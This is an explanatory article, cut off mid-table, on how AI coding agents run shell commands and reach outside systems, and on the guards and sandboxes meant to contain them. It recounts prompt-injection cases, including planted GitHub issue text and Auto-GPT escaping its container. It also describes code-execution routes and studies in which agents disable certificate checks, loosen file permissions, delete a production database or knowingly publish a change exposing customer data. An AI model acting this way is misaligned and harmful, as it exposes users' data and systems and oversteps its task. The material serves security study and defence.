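# Insecure Interaction by AI Agents with External Systems: Remote Code Execution and the Limits of Command-Line Guardrails

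## How an AI agent runs commands and reaches other systems

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it repeatedly choose actions and carry them out through tools. Some tools read files or search the web. In most coding agents, the most powerful tool runs commands in a shell, a program such as Bash that interprets a line of text and starts other programs from it. Like a person at a shell, an agent with a shell tool can install software, delete a directory, copy a database or log in to a remote server. OpenAI describes coding agents as taking over tasks that people previously had to carry out directly, including running commands.

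An insecure interaction is an action by an agent on a shell or an outside service that exposes data, weakens a protection or runs untrusted code, whether or not an attacker caused it. Developers try to prevent such actions by checking the command before it runs and limiting the program while it runs. An ordinary request illustrates both. A user opens a terminal in a JavaScript project, starts an agent and types "set up this project and run its tests."

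### From the request to a proposed command

The model only takes in and produces text, so the program around it has to run any commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this program for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal. Codex places the user's request at the end of a longer prompt, after general instructions, a list of the available tools, a message about file and network permissions, any standing instructions from the user, and the current directory and shell. The tools include a shell tool, which accepts a command, a working directory and a time limit.

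The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here the first call would probably read the project's README file. Codex runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The next reply might request `npm ci`, which uses npm, the usual package manager for JavaScript, to install the packages that the project lists. The reply after that might request `npm test`. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the user.

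Bolin points out that a single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each new prompt contains the earlier calls and their output. So a README the agent opened in the first minute is still part of the model's input when it picks its fiftieth command, unless Codex has compressed the conversation since.

A command guard checks each command an agent proposes before it reaches the shell. The guard allows the command, refuses it or escalates it, which means holding it until a person approves. Guards often use an allowlist of commands that may run without asking and a denylist of commands that may not run. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows an example of an approval prompt. It displays the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and a question asking whether to proceed. The user can approve once, approve every later command of the same form,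 or refuse. Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules, so an instruction in the model's prompt may change what the model attempts but not what it is permitted to do.

A user who clicks "yes" to `npm test` sees only those two words. npm then looks up the script named "test" in the project's `package.json` file and runs whatever command it finds there.

### What the shell does with a line of text

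Suppose the model had written something slightly longer:

```
cd "$APP_DIR" && npm test | tail -n 40
```

This line tells the shell to go to the directory named in the variable `APP_DIR`, run the tests, and keep the last forty lines of output. The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2024) sets out the order in which a shell processes it.

The shell first splits the text into words and operators. The `&&` and the `|` are operators, and the quotation marks keep the directory name as one word even if it contains a space. The shell then parses the line into commands, here a `cd` followed by a pipeline of two programs that runs only if the `cd` succeeds. Before running each command, it performs expansion, which here means replacing `$APP_DIR` with the variable's value, and then handles any redirection. If the line ended in `> results.txt`, the shell would open that file and would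 not pass the operator or the file name to the program as arguments.

The shell now decides what to execute. It carries out `cd` itself. For `npm`, it searches the directories listed in the `PATH` variable, unless a shell function has the same name, in which case it runs the function. Bash then starts the program by copying itself into a new process and replacing the copy with the program, a scheme called fork and exec. *Building blocks*, a tutorial chapter on Bash, places this step after all of the analysis above. The pipe connects the output of `npm` to the input of `tail`. Finally, the shell collects an exit status, a number that indicates success or failure. By default, a pipeline's status is that of its last program, so if the tests in the line above fail but `tail` succeeds, an agent that checks only the status will wrongly conclude that the tests passed.

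The text of a command does not always show which programs it will start. It does not contain the values of variables, and an expansion may even produce the program's name. In command substitution, the shell runs one command during expansion and inserts its output into the line it is still preparing. The Open Group gives an example in which the shell lists a directory only if a certain variable is empty, so the same text may start a program in one session but not in another. The shell also executes each complete command before parsing the next, so an earlier line can change the meaning of a later one. A guard that reads the text beforehand has to predict the results of these steps.

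### What the started program inherits

The command `npm test` starts a test runner, which loads the project's code and the packages that code depends on, and may start other programs. On a Unix-like system, a new process normally runs as the same user as the process that started it and receives a copy of that process's environment variables. These are named values that programs read at startup, and they often include passwords and access tokens. The agent runs as the person who launched it, so the test runner and any programs it starts normally run as that person too.

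Every program in this chain can open whatever the user can open, including the private keys that log the user in to other machines, and can use the user's network connection, so it doesn't have to steal a password. Anthropic describes commands outside the Claude Code sandbox as having "your full access". The sandbox is off by default, and even when it is on, commands can read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user lists files to protect. OpenAI's Codex has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, local commands have no network access by default and can write only to the project's folder and temporary directories.

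An agent's abilities to read files and send data are most dangerous in combination. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the company's sandbox, argues for limiting both file and network access. It warns that a compromised agent could send out files such as SSH keys, which are credentials for remote login, if its network access were not limited, and that it could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access if its file access were not limited.

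Besides running shell commands, an agent can reach other systems through MCP servers, which are programs that offer it tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, such as a connection to a calendar or an issue tracker. Anthropic states that local MCP servers in Claude Code run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, and Bolin notes that Codex leaves MCP tools to enforce their own guardrails. If a server is connected to an online account, the agent can also act in that account with whatever rights the connection has.

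Running a typical project's tests requires access to the project folder and perhaps a package registry, but the process that runs them may be able to reach all of the user's files and accounts. This excess access is why a small error or malicious act can do so much damage.

### Text from strangers, and three causes of an insecure action

When the tests finish, their output goes back into the prompt. By then, some of what the agent has read is untrusted content, meaning text or files that someone other than its user may have written, such as the README, a package's installation messages, or an error message from somebody else's library. The model receives all of it in the same stream as the user's request. Codex attaches roles to messages to indicate how much weight each should have, but a sentence in a README can still influence the next command.

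In prompt injection, someone places instructions in untrusted content and the model follows them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, calls this form indirect because the attacker never addresses the agent and only leaves text where the agent will retrieve it. The survey considers this attacker the most constrained in its scheme and also highly realistic. It distinguishes this attack from malicious software packages, which can do harm without containing instructions for the model, and from "poisoned" tools, which carry instructions in their names or descriptions or contain harmful code.

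An agent can also act insecurely without any attacker, because the model may make a mistake. When asked to set up the project, it might misremember a package name and install something a stranger published, or run a test suite that empties tables while the environment holds the live database's password. Ordinary chatbots also invent facts, and Kim and colleagues treat this as a risk that autonomy and access to an environment increase.

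*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) documents a case of a planted instruction. The team, at IBM Research, tested a proprietary assistant that diagnoses bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone allowed to file a report could include text that the assistant would read once the repository's owner, acting in good faith, tagged the report for analysis. The testers used this route to run their own commands on the machines that hosted the assistant.

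The remaining cause is a flaw in the agent's software, which can cause harm even when the model is not involved. In their second test, Eykholt and colleagues examined a platform for building chatbot agents and found that a debugging interface ran user-supplied Python code directly on the backend. The code never passed through the model, so even a model with perfect judgement could not have stopped it.

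These causes combine in practice. In the GitHub case, the planted text prompted the harmful action, and a weak command check and poor isolation of the host let it succeed. Separating the causes is still useful because their remedies differ. Better training may make mistakes rarer and injections harder, but only a repair to the program closes a software flaw. A guard usually cannot distinguish the causes, because a command that deletes the wrong directory looks the same whether the model made a mistake or an attacker prompted it.

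### Remote code execution when running code is the job

Remote code execution (RCE) means that an outsider's code runs on a machine without the owner's authorisation. RCE is easy to identify on a conventional web server. The server exists to answer requests, so if a visitor can make it run a program of their choice, the server has a security flaw.

An agent's job is to run code, much of it new and much of it written by people the user has never met. When the user asks for `npm test`, the command runs code from every package the tests load, and nobody calls this remote code execution (RCE). If one package's author had added a few lines that send the user's keys elsewhere, most people would call it an attack, even though every command had been approved. Code runs in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing whose code it was and with what authority it ran.

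Each of the two IBM tests concerns one half of that question. The developers of the GitHub assistant told the testers that a user who tags a report for review consents to every action the agent then performs, which would mean there was no RCE to find. Eykholt and colleagues reject this view because the person who tags the report may be unable to see the planted instructions. Their objection seems right, since agreeing to a task does not mean agreeing to whatever a third party writes into it. On the chatbot platform, users were supposed to run their own Python, so the testers did not count a deliberately malicious agent as a finding. They tested whether the code could reach beyond the agent's intended scope and found that it could. The container had unrestricted outbound connections and held certificates and internal system data. Its storage also persisted from one instance to the next, so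 one user might be able to read what another had left behind.

### Guards before, sandboxes during

Before a command runs, a command guard decides whether to allow it. In a sandbox, the operating system limits what a running program can read, write or reach. OpenAI divides Codex's controls similarly. The sandbox mode determines what a command can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval.

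Before `npm test` runs, the guard checks the command text and, in some configurations, a second model's assessment of it. Once the guard approves the command, it does no further checks. The sandbox applies while the command runs, each time the test runner, or any program it starts, tries to open a file or a connection. Anthropic explains that this limit holds whatever the model chose to run, even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

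A sandbox does not make a guard redundant. A test script that deletes the project's own source code stays inside the folder it may write to, so the operating system does not block it. The sandbox also allows an agent to publish unfinished code to a server on the list of permitted hosts, though a guard that escalates every `git push` could catch this. Sandboxes and guards also differ in which tools they cover. In Claude Code, the sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start, but not to the file tools or MCP servers. Claude Code's permission rules cover nearly every tool, but for an MCP server they control only whether the agent may make a call, not what the server does after receiving it.

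## The forms of insecure interaction

Most insecure interactions start programs whose code does not appear in the command, as `npm ci` and `npm test` do. Insecure interactions take eight main forms. In six, the agent runs code that nobody has checked. In the other two, leaked secrets and weakened protections, every program involved may be familiar and harmless.

### Code from outside the project

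Many developer tools offer a one-line installer, which downloads a script and passes it straight to a shell:

```
curl -fsSL "$INSTALLER_URL" | sh
```

Here `curl` fetches the script and `sh` executes it. People install programming languages this way every day, usually without trouble. But the command contains only an address, and whoever controls the server can change what that address returns. If an agent downloads the script to read it and then runs this line, it fetches the script a second time and may execute a different version from the one it read. HTTPS confirms which server answered, but not that the file is the one its publisher meant to release. To check the origin properly, the agent would have to verify a digital signature, or compare the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) with a value the publisher provides somewhere else. An agent can also download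 the script and execute it in separate commands, many steps apart, and the later command then looks like running any other local file.

Package managers download code too, from registries where almost anyone can publish. When npm installs a package, it can run scripts that the package's author supplied. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling the C code in a database driver for the user's machine. npm has long run them by default, both for the packages a project names and for their dependencies, though the option `--ignore-scripts` turns them off. Python's pip mostly copies files into place when it installs from a ready-built archive, but to install from a source archive it has to run the package's own build code first.

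The command `npm ci` installs the exact package versions in the project's lock file, often several hundred of them, without naming any in the command itself. It compares each download with a recorded hash. A match shows that the package is the one the project's developers recorded, but not that it is safe. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that somebody would have to verify every package to keep out malware disguised as useful packages. That conflicts with the purpose of vibe coding, in which a person describes a program and leaves the agent to write and run it.

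### Code already in the project

A build or test command runs whatever code the project folder contains. Pytest, a common test runner for Python, imports the `conftest.py` file beside the tests before it runs the first one. This file typically creates a temporary database for the tests to query. Rust's build tool, Cargo, compiles and runs a package's build script before it compiles the package itself, so `cargo build` can execute the package author's code even if the user never starts the finished program.

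The command `pytest` runs whatever code is in the test files, which can change between runs. A coding agent makes many of those changes itself, editing a test with its file tool and then running it. A user who permanently approves `pytest` after one harmless run has therefore also approved any code the test files later contain.

Configuration files can start programs as well. Git, the version-control program, runs scripts called hooks at certain moments, and many teams use one to format their code before each commit. When an agent runs `git commit -m "Fix typo"` in such a project, the formatter runs too, although it does not appear in the command. Git does not copy hooks along with a repository, but a package's install script can set them up, so installing a package may determine what every later commit runs. Agents have similar settings. To connect one to a local MCP server, the user typically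 puts the command that starts the server in a configuration file.

Plugins may run code without a shell command. An advisory in GCVE, a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes an agent framework that executes the Python files in its plugin folders whenever the plugin system starts. The framework does not check signatures or confine the code. Anyone who can get a file into one of those folders can therefore run code on the machine, and a guard that checks shell commands may not detect it.

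Skills combine several of these routes. A skill is a reusable bundle of instructions, often with helper scripts, templates or configuration, that equips an agent for one kind of task. For *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 155 test cases in which the user's request is harmless but the skill or its surroundings contain something harmful. In one kind of case, the agent has to repair a broken build, and a tampered wrapper (a small script that starts another program) takes over execution while the agent continues the repair. They check the files and logs from each run for traces of the unsafe behaviour, since the agent's final answer may not reveal it.

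### Data that turns into code

To save a complex object to disk, a program turns it into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialisation. Python's built-in format, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call functions. Loading a stranger's pickle file can therefore run the stranger's code. An agent measuring a trained model's accuracy may run `python evaluate.py model.pkl`, which looks just like a command that reads a table of numbers.

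A plainer format helps only if the program that loads it handles the data safely. JSON is a text format that contains no functions, but another GCVE entry describes how older versions of SINEC NMS, a network-management product, unsafely turned uploaded JSON into Java objects. Someone who already had privileges on the system could upload crafted JSON to run code with full administrator rights. The flaw was in the loader, so neither the file's type nor the command that opens it is a reliable warning sign.

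Text from a remote service can also become code if a program pastes it into a shell command. Suppose a tool builds a commit command from the title of a bug report, and the title is "Fix R&D totals". Without quotation marks around the title, the shell treats `&` as an operator. It runs everything up to the "R" in the background and then looks for a program called `D`. This causes only a confusing error message, but someone could deliberately write a title that makes the shell start a program. Quoting the title helps only if the tool also handles any quotation marks inside it. A more reliable fix is to start Git directly, without a shell, and pass it the title as a separate argument.

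A guard can at least inspect the title when the agent writes the whole command line itself. If an MCP server builds the command line instead, the guard receives only a call to a tool that creates commits, with some text as a parameter, and the shell then runs on the server's side of the call.

Velida's *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* shows the ordinary defence, checking the input, in a health-data chatbot he built. Many of its tools expect a date, and the program rejects any text from the model that it cannot interpret as one. This works because a valid date can contain little else. A shell tool, however, expects a program, and no comparably simple check separates safe programs from harmful ones. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* argues that cleaning the input is not enough for agents that generate code, because crafted prompts can get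 past filters, and that developers must strictly control how and where the code runs.

### Harm without any new code

Agents can also expose data without running unfamiliar code. Many developers keep access tokens in a file named `.env` inside the project. If a developer asks the agent to save the day's work, the agent may run `git add .`, which includes every new or changed file that Git has not been told to ignore, and then `git commit` and `git push`. If `.env` is not ignored, this uploads the tokens, although none of the commands names them or their file. The commands also do not show who can read the remote repository, which determines whether the upload matters.

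An agent's own records can also leak credentials. If the agent puts a token directly into a command, the token also appears in later prompts. If it writes `$API_TOKEN` instead, the command contains only the variable's name, but a debugging option that prints the details of a web request may still put the value in the output. With a hosted model, the company that runs the model then receives the token. Kim and colleagues list unintended tool outputs and logging, along with deliberate theft, among the ways agents leak personal data such as financial and medical records.

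When an agent weakens a protection, it is often responding to an error message. On a company network, a download may fail because the proxy presents a certificate that the user's machine does not recognise. TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, relies on such certificates to confirm a server's identity. The quickest fix is `curl -k`, which skips the check and so allows the download from whichever machine answers. An agent may respond to "permission denied" with `chmod 777`, which lets every user of the computer read, change and run a file. It may also start a test database in Docker, a program for running software in containers, with the option `-p 5432:5432`, which by default opens the port to other machines on the network as well as to the user's own.

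These are the easiest forms to spot, because `-k` and `777` are visible in the command. But many programs also read such settings from an environment variable or a configuration file, so one command can change the setting and a later, ordinary command then runs without the protection. `chmod 777` is harmless on a scratch folder in a throwaway container but a serious mistake on a folder of private keys.

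### OWASP's "Unexpected Code Execution"

Security teams usually sort dangers like these using published lists. OWASP, an online community led by a nonprofit foundation, publishes several, which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes as a common baseline for security programmes. OWASP (2025) released its list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, in December 2025 and credits more than 100 experts with its development. Two members of Microsoft's AI Red Team sat on the list's review board. OWASP's concern with coding agents has grown since then. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks are coding agents.

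The fifth entry, ASI05, is "Unexpected Code Execution". According to Velida's account of OWASP's definition, agents often generate and execute code, and attackers can exploit this ability, or an agent's built-in tools, to execute code remotely, misuse the local machine or access internal systems. Prompt injection, tool misuse and unsafe serialisation can all turn text into executable behaviour that nobody intended. The entry focuses on execution that leads to host or container compromise, sandbox escape, or persistence, in which the intruder keeps access after the original task ends.

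The definition includes execution that is merely unexpected, so an agent's own mistake can qualify. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, uses narrower wording from the release candidate, in which crafted prompts or poisoned inputs trigger the unsafe execution. Its example also involves an attacker. Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, opens a web page containing instructions to download and run a script, and follows them. The script runs inside a container, then escapes to the host through a misconfiguration.

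OWASP attaches seven recommendations to the entry, most of which Velida quotes. Developers should validate the model's output before using it, as OWASP's earlier list for language models advised, keep agents away from direct access to production systems, and run security tests before release. They should ban `eval`, a function in many programming languages that runs a string as code, from production agents. Agents should never run as root, the administrator account with full privileges. Their code should run in containers with strict limits, including on network access, and where possible with access to only one working directory. OWASP also wants developers to block packages with known vulnerabilities, isolate sessions from one another, validate generated code before running it, and require human approval for runs with elevated rights. Developers should keep any allowlist for automatic execution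 under version control, so that every change is recorded. Velida also mentions static analysis and monitoring at run time.

This advice suits some forms much better than others. Velida's chatbot loses nothing from the ban on `eval` because it has twelve read-only tools and no shell. A coding agent's shell tool, like `eval`, takes a string and runs it, so banning that would remove the agent's main ability. A block on packages with known vulnerabilities will not catch a malicious package published this morning, and an allowlist that contains `npm test` leaves the test code unchecked. The restricted container covers the most forms of any recommendation because it can confine code from any source, but it does little to protect a secret that the agent commits to a repository it is allowed to push to.

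### Overlap with tool misuse and the supply chain

Two other entries on the list cover many of the same risks. ASI02, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", covers an agent that stays within its authorised privileges but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, a software vendor's explanation, gives deleting valuable data as an example. ASI04, "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", covers compromised or altered third-party components. Microsoft lists tools, plugins, registries and update channels among these components.

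The entries overlap because each depends on a different test. Tool misuse depends on whether the agent used a permitted tool badly, the supply-chain entry on where a component came from and whether someone tampered with it, and unexpected code execution on what ran and what it did to the machine. A package with a malicious install script can meet all three tests, because the agent had permission to run npm, a third party supplied the package, and its code ran on the host. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI05*, another vendor's summary, lists chains of legitimate tools that together achieve RCE as a common pattern of unexpected code execution.

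OWASP's own examples show that its categories overlap. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the post that launched the list, assigns an exploit of GitHub's MCP server to the supply chain category. In the version on Sotiropoulos's slides, an attacker supplies metadata or parameters that make the tool return suggestions for further actions, and the agent follows them with its own GitHub credentials. That would fit just as well under ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack". Kim and colleagues cite an attack on private GitHub repositories, very likely the same one, as an example of prompt injection.

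The launch post also lists an incident at Replit, a coding platform, under ASI10, "Rogue Agents". The agent deleted a production database, which could equally count as tool misuse under the boundary Galileo describes.

### Where academic taxonomies draw the lines

Kim and colleagues group six attack vectors by how much access the attacker has at the time of the attack. An external attacker can only manipulate resources that the agent may retrieve, a user-level attacker can influence the agent's input, and an internal attacker can alter its model or memory. The scheme separates malicious packages from poisoned tools, while OWASP's supply-chain entry can cover both. It helps identify who could cause an event, but it has no vector for an agent that runs `chmod 777` on its own initiative, because that case has no attacker.

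Jin and colleagues organise their taxonomy by type of failure, with six risk domains of five categories each. One domain covers execution through compromised interpreters, loaders, runtimes, protocols or environment boundaries, and it accounts for 26 of the 155 cases. Serialisation, interpreters and toolchains each have their own category within this domain, so OWASP's single entry on code execution corresponds to several of theirs. Compromised dependencies belong to a different domain, together with poisoned knowledge sources. Jin and colleagues label the attack method separately because one method can lead to different failures and one failure can result from different methods.

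The table below matches the eight forms to the nearest headings in each of the three schemes. The matches are approximate because none of the schemes classifies these eight forms.

| Form | OWASP | Kim and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download and run | ASI05, often ASI04 | Malicious data injection | Runtime and toolchain compromise |
| Package install scripts | ASI04 and ASI05 | Malicious data injection | Dependency and release-chain compromise |
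| Build and test code | ASI05 | Malicious data injection | Runtime and toolchain compromise |
| Configuration, hooks, plugins | ASI04 and ASI05 | Tool poisoning, for plugins | Runtime and toolchain compromise |
| Serialised data | ASI05 | Malicious data injection | Serialisation and loader abuse |
| Remote text in a shell | ASI05 | Malicious data injection, or indirect prompt injection if the model acts on the text | Interpreter and query exploitation |
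| Exposed secrets | ASI02 or ASI03 (identity and privilege abuse) | None, if the agent made a mistake | Output-channel data leakage |
| Weakened protections | ASI02 | None, if the agent made a mistake | Planning-scope and safety degradation |

Even a shared term such as "supply chain" can differ in scope between sources. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) divides threats into a data supply chain and a tool supply chain. The data supply chain includes instructions or falsehoods that enter the agent's current context or long-term memory. OWASP places most of these under goal hijack and memory poisoning. The tool supply chain covers a tool's discovery, implementation and invocation. A malicious plugin would be an implementation problem, while a bug title that reaches a shell through a tool call looks more like an invocation problem. A product that "secures the agentic supply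 chain" may therefore cover much more or much less, depending on which definition its maker uses.

### One event, several headings

Suppose an agent sets up an unfamiliar project, and the README recommends a helper package. The agent installs it. The package's install script reads an access token from the environment and sends it to a stranger's server.

On OWASP's list, this could be goal hijack, because text in a README changed what the agent did. It could also be a supply-chain vulnerability, unexpected code execution, or identity and privilege abuse, since the script used a token inherited from the agent. Kim and colleagues would find both an indirect prompt injection and a malicious package. Jin and colleagues' benchmark counts each case towards only one category, so this one would have to go under the compromised dependency, the leaked data or some other single failure. They had two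 language models judge whether each case was in the right category, and both accepted more than 85 per cent of the placements, though a correctly placed case may also fit other categories.

The choice of label affects what a guardrail's maker can claim. A guard that blocks any download piped into a shell stops one form of RCE, but it would have allowed the helper package. A scanner that compares packages with a list of known malware would have caught the package only if it was already on the list. A sandbox without network access beyond the package registry could have kept the token from leaving, but the install script would still have run. The makers of all three could truthfully say that their product "protects against RCE", although each protects against only some forms.

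The same problem affects any figure for coverage, the share of insecure interactions of a given kind that a guardrail can observe and stop. A guard that reads command text can score well if "RCE" means suspicious shell commands. But if the term also includes install scripts, test code, plugins and serialised files, many of the dangerous cases involve a command as ordinary as `npm ci`, and some involve no command at all.

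## How often agents act insecurely

Agents act insecurely even when nobody attacks them. *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025) was an early attempt to measure how often. The researchers, all at Microsoft, gave the open-source agent OpenHands 93 routine setup tasks, such as installing a project's dependencies or configuring a database. They ran the tasks in a Linux container with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the Sonnet versions of Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4, and added no security instructions of their own.

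### Setup work with no attacker

The runs produced 455 trajectories, each the full record of an agent's steps on one task, with 12,462 steps in total. About 21 per cent of the trajectories contained at least one insecure step. The share ranged from 16 per cent with GPT-4o to 27 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

Kozak and colleagues sorted the insecure steps into four categories from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. The agents most often exposed sensitive information, for example by putting a password in a script or on a command line, where other processes may see it. These exposures made up 52 to 71 per cent of each model's insecure steps. The agents also set file permissions too broadly, ran downloaded scripts without checking them, and switched off protections such as the SSH check that confirms a server's identity. Claude 4 Sonnet's 73 insecure steps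 consisted of 52 exposures, 10 loose permissions, 5 unchecked downloads, 4 disabled protections and 2 others.

Many of these steps probably did little harm where they happened. In the published examples, the agent gives a test database the password `benchmark_pass` and skips the identity check on a connection to its own machine. The same steps on a company server would expose real passwords.

GPT-4o classified the steps. The team first labelled 500 steps by hand and found 18 insecure ones, then wrote a detection prompt and revised it based on its mistakes on those steps. The final prompt flagged 11 of the 18 and none of the secure steps. Its 98.6 per cent accuracy means little, since labelling every step secure would score 96.4 per cent. The team also tested the prompt on the same steps they had used to tune it, so it may do worse on new ones. It flagged 1.8 per cent of all steps, but if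 it missed the same share of insecure steps everywhere, the true rate was about 3 per cent.

The prompt required GPT-4o to treat doubtful steps as secure and to accept package installs unless they introduced an explicit vulnerability. An `npm ci` that ran a stranger's install script would normally have been judged secure. The 21 per cent therefore consists mostly of faults visible in the command and leaves out most cases where unseen code runs.

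Trajectories without an insecure step succeeded more often. With GPT-4.1, 55 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 31 per cent of trajectories that had one. An agent that gets stuck takes more steps and may try more workarounds, so this difference doesn't show that careful agents do better work. In 57 per cent of the insecure trajectories, the first insecure step came in the second half.

Kozak and colleagues also tested whether prompting could correct the insecure steps. They queried the models again at the flagged steps, adding either a short security reminder or the detector's explanation of the problem, and ran the detector on the new answers. On average, a reminder at the start of the session fixed 64.5 per cent of the steps, a reminder just before the step fixed 65.0 per cent, and the detector's explanation fixed 70.1 per cent. GPT-4.1 corrected nearly all of its flagged steps and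 Claude 4 Sonnet about half.

These figures come from replayed steps. In a live session, a corrected step might have changed what the agent did next or kept it from finishing the task. The detector also graded the corrections, so some "fixed" steps may still be insecure but harder for it to detect. GPT-4.1's perfect score with a well-timed reminder is based on at most 21 steps.

### Later studies of ordinary work

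The newest model in that study dates from May 2025. Later studies use newer models but define the fault differently, so they can't show directly whether the 21 per cent has fallen.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on routine coding, file and testing tasks, using models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model read the logs and marked any change to the environment that the task did not need, such as an extra package or an edited system setting. The highest reported rate was 53 per cent, but on the code-writing tasks no agent exceeded 10 per cent, and some stayed at or near zero. This measure is much broader than that of Kozak and colleagues, because an unneeded package may bring in untrusted code but is not necessarily a security fault.

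Agents also tend to write less secure code when the code around them is insecure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compared agents' work in secure and insecure parts of real C and C++ projects, and found a gap in secure results of 25 to 49 per cent. Telling the agents to follow the project's conventions widened the gap to between 39 and 55 per cent, while warnings against copying bugs, or general security reminders, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 per cent. In 69.9 per cent of later reviews of the code, the agents identified the vulnerabilities they had introduced. This may be why reminders worked for Kozak and colleagues, as the models often already had the knowledge but needed prompting to apply it.

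### What agents leave in repositories

Besides running commands on one machine, agents write build scripts and deployment settings that other machines will run. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) searched such files for security smells, patterns that suggest a risk without proving one. They used AIDev, a dataset of coding agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review. The curated version of AIDev contains 33,596 pull requests, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Sakib and colleagues examined 16,112 changes to sensitive files, such as shell scripts and build server settings, in 4,022 pull requests.

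Two language models searched the added lines in each change for smells, and a smell counted if either model flagged it. In a test on 376 changes labelled by people, about 91 per cent of the models' flags were correct, and the models found about 78 per cent of the smells.

They flagged 38.9 per cent of the pull requests and found 8,701 smells in all. Problems with supply-chain integrity accounted for 82.3 per cent of the smells. Most of these were loose references to outside components. For example, a build file might refer to `v4` of a component, a label that the publisher can later attach to different code. Such references are a weakness, but human developers use them all the time, and they usually cause no harm.

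Hard-coded credentials were far rarer and far more serious. The judges flagged 294 possible secrets. Sakib and colleagues could label 272 of them and found that only 74 were genuine. People had introduced 50 of these and agents had introduced 24. Even if each of the 24 came from a different pull request, agents added a genuine secret in only about 0.6 per cent of the 4,022 pull requests. Reviewers and security tools reported just 14 of the 74 before the code was merged.

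The study has no comparison group of code written without agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) has one. It studies 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and a matched human baseline. The odds that agent code contained a security smell were 0.63 times those for human code, mainly because agents wrote fewer hard-coded credentials and fewer constructs like `eval`. The data end in July 2025. They cover only submitted code, so they don't show whether agents are also more careful than people with the commands they run while working.

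### Tests that plant the danger

An agent may never encounter a malicious package or a tempting shortcut during an ordinary task, so safety benchmarks include them deliberately. *SABER* (2026), for instance, draws on situations such as a request to free disk space quickly, where either a careful repair or a broad deletion would work.

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 212 tasks of this kind for *V3AST-Bench* and tested 11 models in five harnesses, the programs that turn a model into an agent. The user asks for the prohibited action in some tasks, while in others the danger is in material the agent encounters, such as a README or a command's output. Each task belongs to one of nine risk types. One type, "untrusted code execution", covers running, importing, building or testing code from a source not established as trustworthy, as well as loading data that can execute code, but not merely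 downloading or reading the code. Another, "security control weakening", covers disabling authentication, certificate checks or audit logs, and bypassing a required check. In one such task, the agent is assigned to merge a pull request whose mandatory test always fails, and the right response is to stop.

After each run, a program checks for evidence of the harm, such as a fake credential in a dummy server's records or files that should not exist. This can catch an install script that steals a token while npm prints an ordinary success message. An agent might avoid harm only because it can't do the job, so every task has a harmless version that uses the same skills. A task counts towards an agent's rate only if the agent passes the harmless version in all four attempts. That task then counts as compromised if any of four runs on the dangerous version causes harm.

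On that measure, rates ran from 18.7 per cent for Qwen3.8-Max in a harness called Pi to 97.7 per cent for the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B in Mini-SWE-agent. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm on 20.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 52.8 per cent for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol passed at least as many of the harmless twins as Opus 4.8 did, but it caused harm on between 56 and 64 per cent of tasks, depending on the harness. Feng and colleagues had turned off the approval checks in Claude Code and Codex, as well as Codex's built-in sandbox, so little besides the model's own judgement held the agents back.

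Newer models have improved most at avoiding untrusted code and destructive operations. Feng and colleagues do not highlight a similar trend for weakened security controls. Unsafe dependencies remain the hardest risk for agents to avoid, because choosing a package version looks like ordinary engineering. In one run, Opus 4.8 restored a package version from an old lock file and confirmed that it worked, but never checked whether it met the project's security requirements.

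Some agents recognised a danger and caused the harm anyway. One task included a skill that recommended a program which secretly wrote junk files. An agent suspected this and tried the program on copies of the data in a temporary folder it called a sandbox. But the folder did not restrict what the program could access, and the program wrote ten junk files to the real workspace. In another task, Kimi-K3 in Codex noted that a change the user wanted would expose customers' data, and considered pausing. It then reasoned that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out pausing, and published the change. In another run with the same model and harness, the agent stopped instead.

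Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, used a harsher method. An attacking agent refined each attack until it succeeded against a stand-in, such as GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Agents SDK, or reached ten rounds. Chen and colleagues then replayed the successful attacks against other agents. The coding part has 165 tasks in which a third party plants the attack and 136 in which the user is the attacker. After each task, a program checks the state of the environment to decide whether the attack worked.

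Three of the nine coding categories relate most directly to code execution: installing malicious code from an untrusted site, writing code that contains `eval`, and adding a shell alias that makes a familiar command destructive. The table shows the percentage of planted attacks that succeeded.

| Agent framework and model | Untrusted installation | `eval` | Risky alias | Average of all nine categories |
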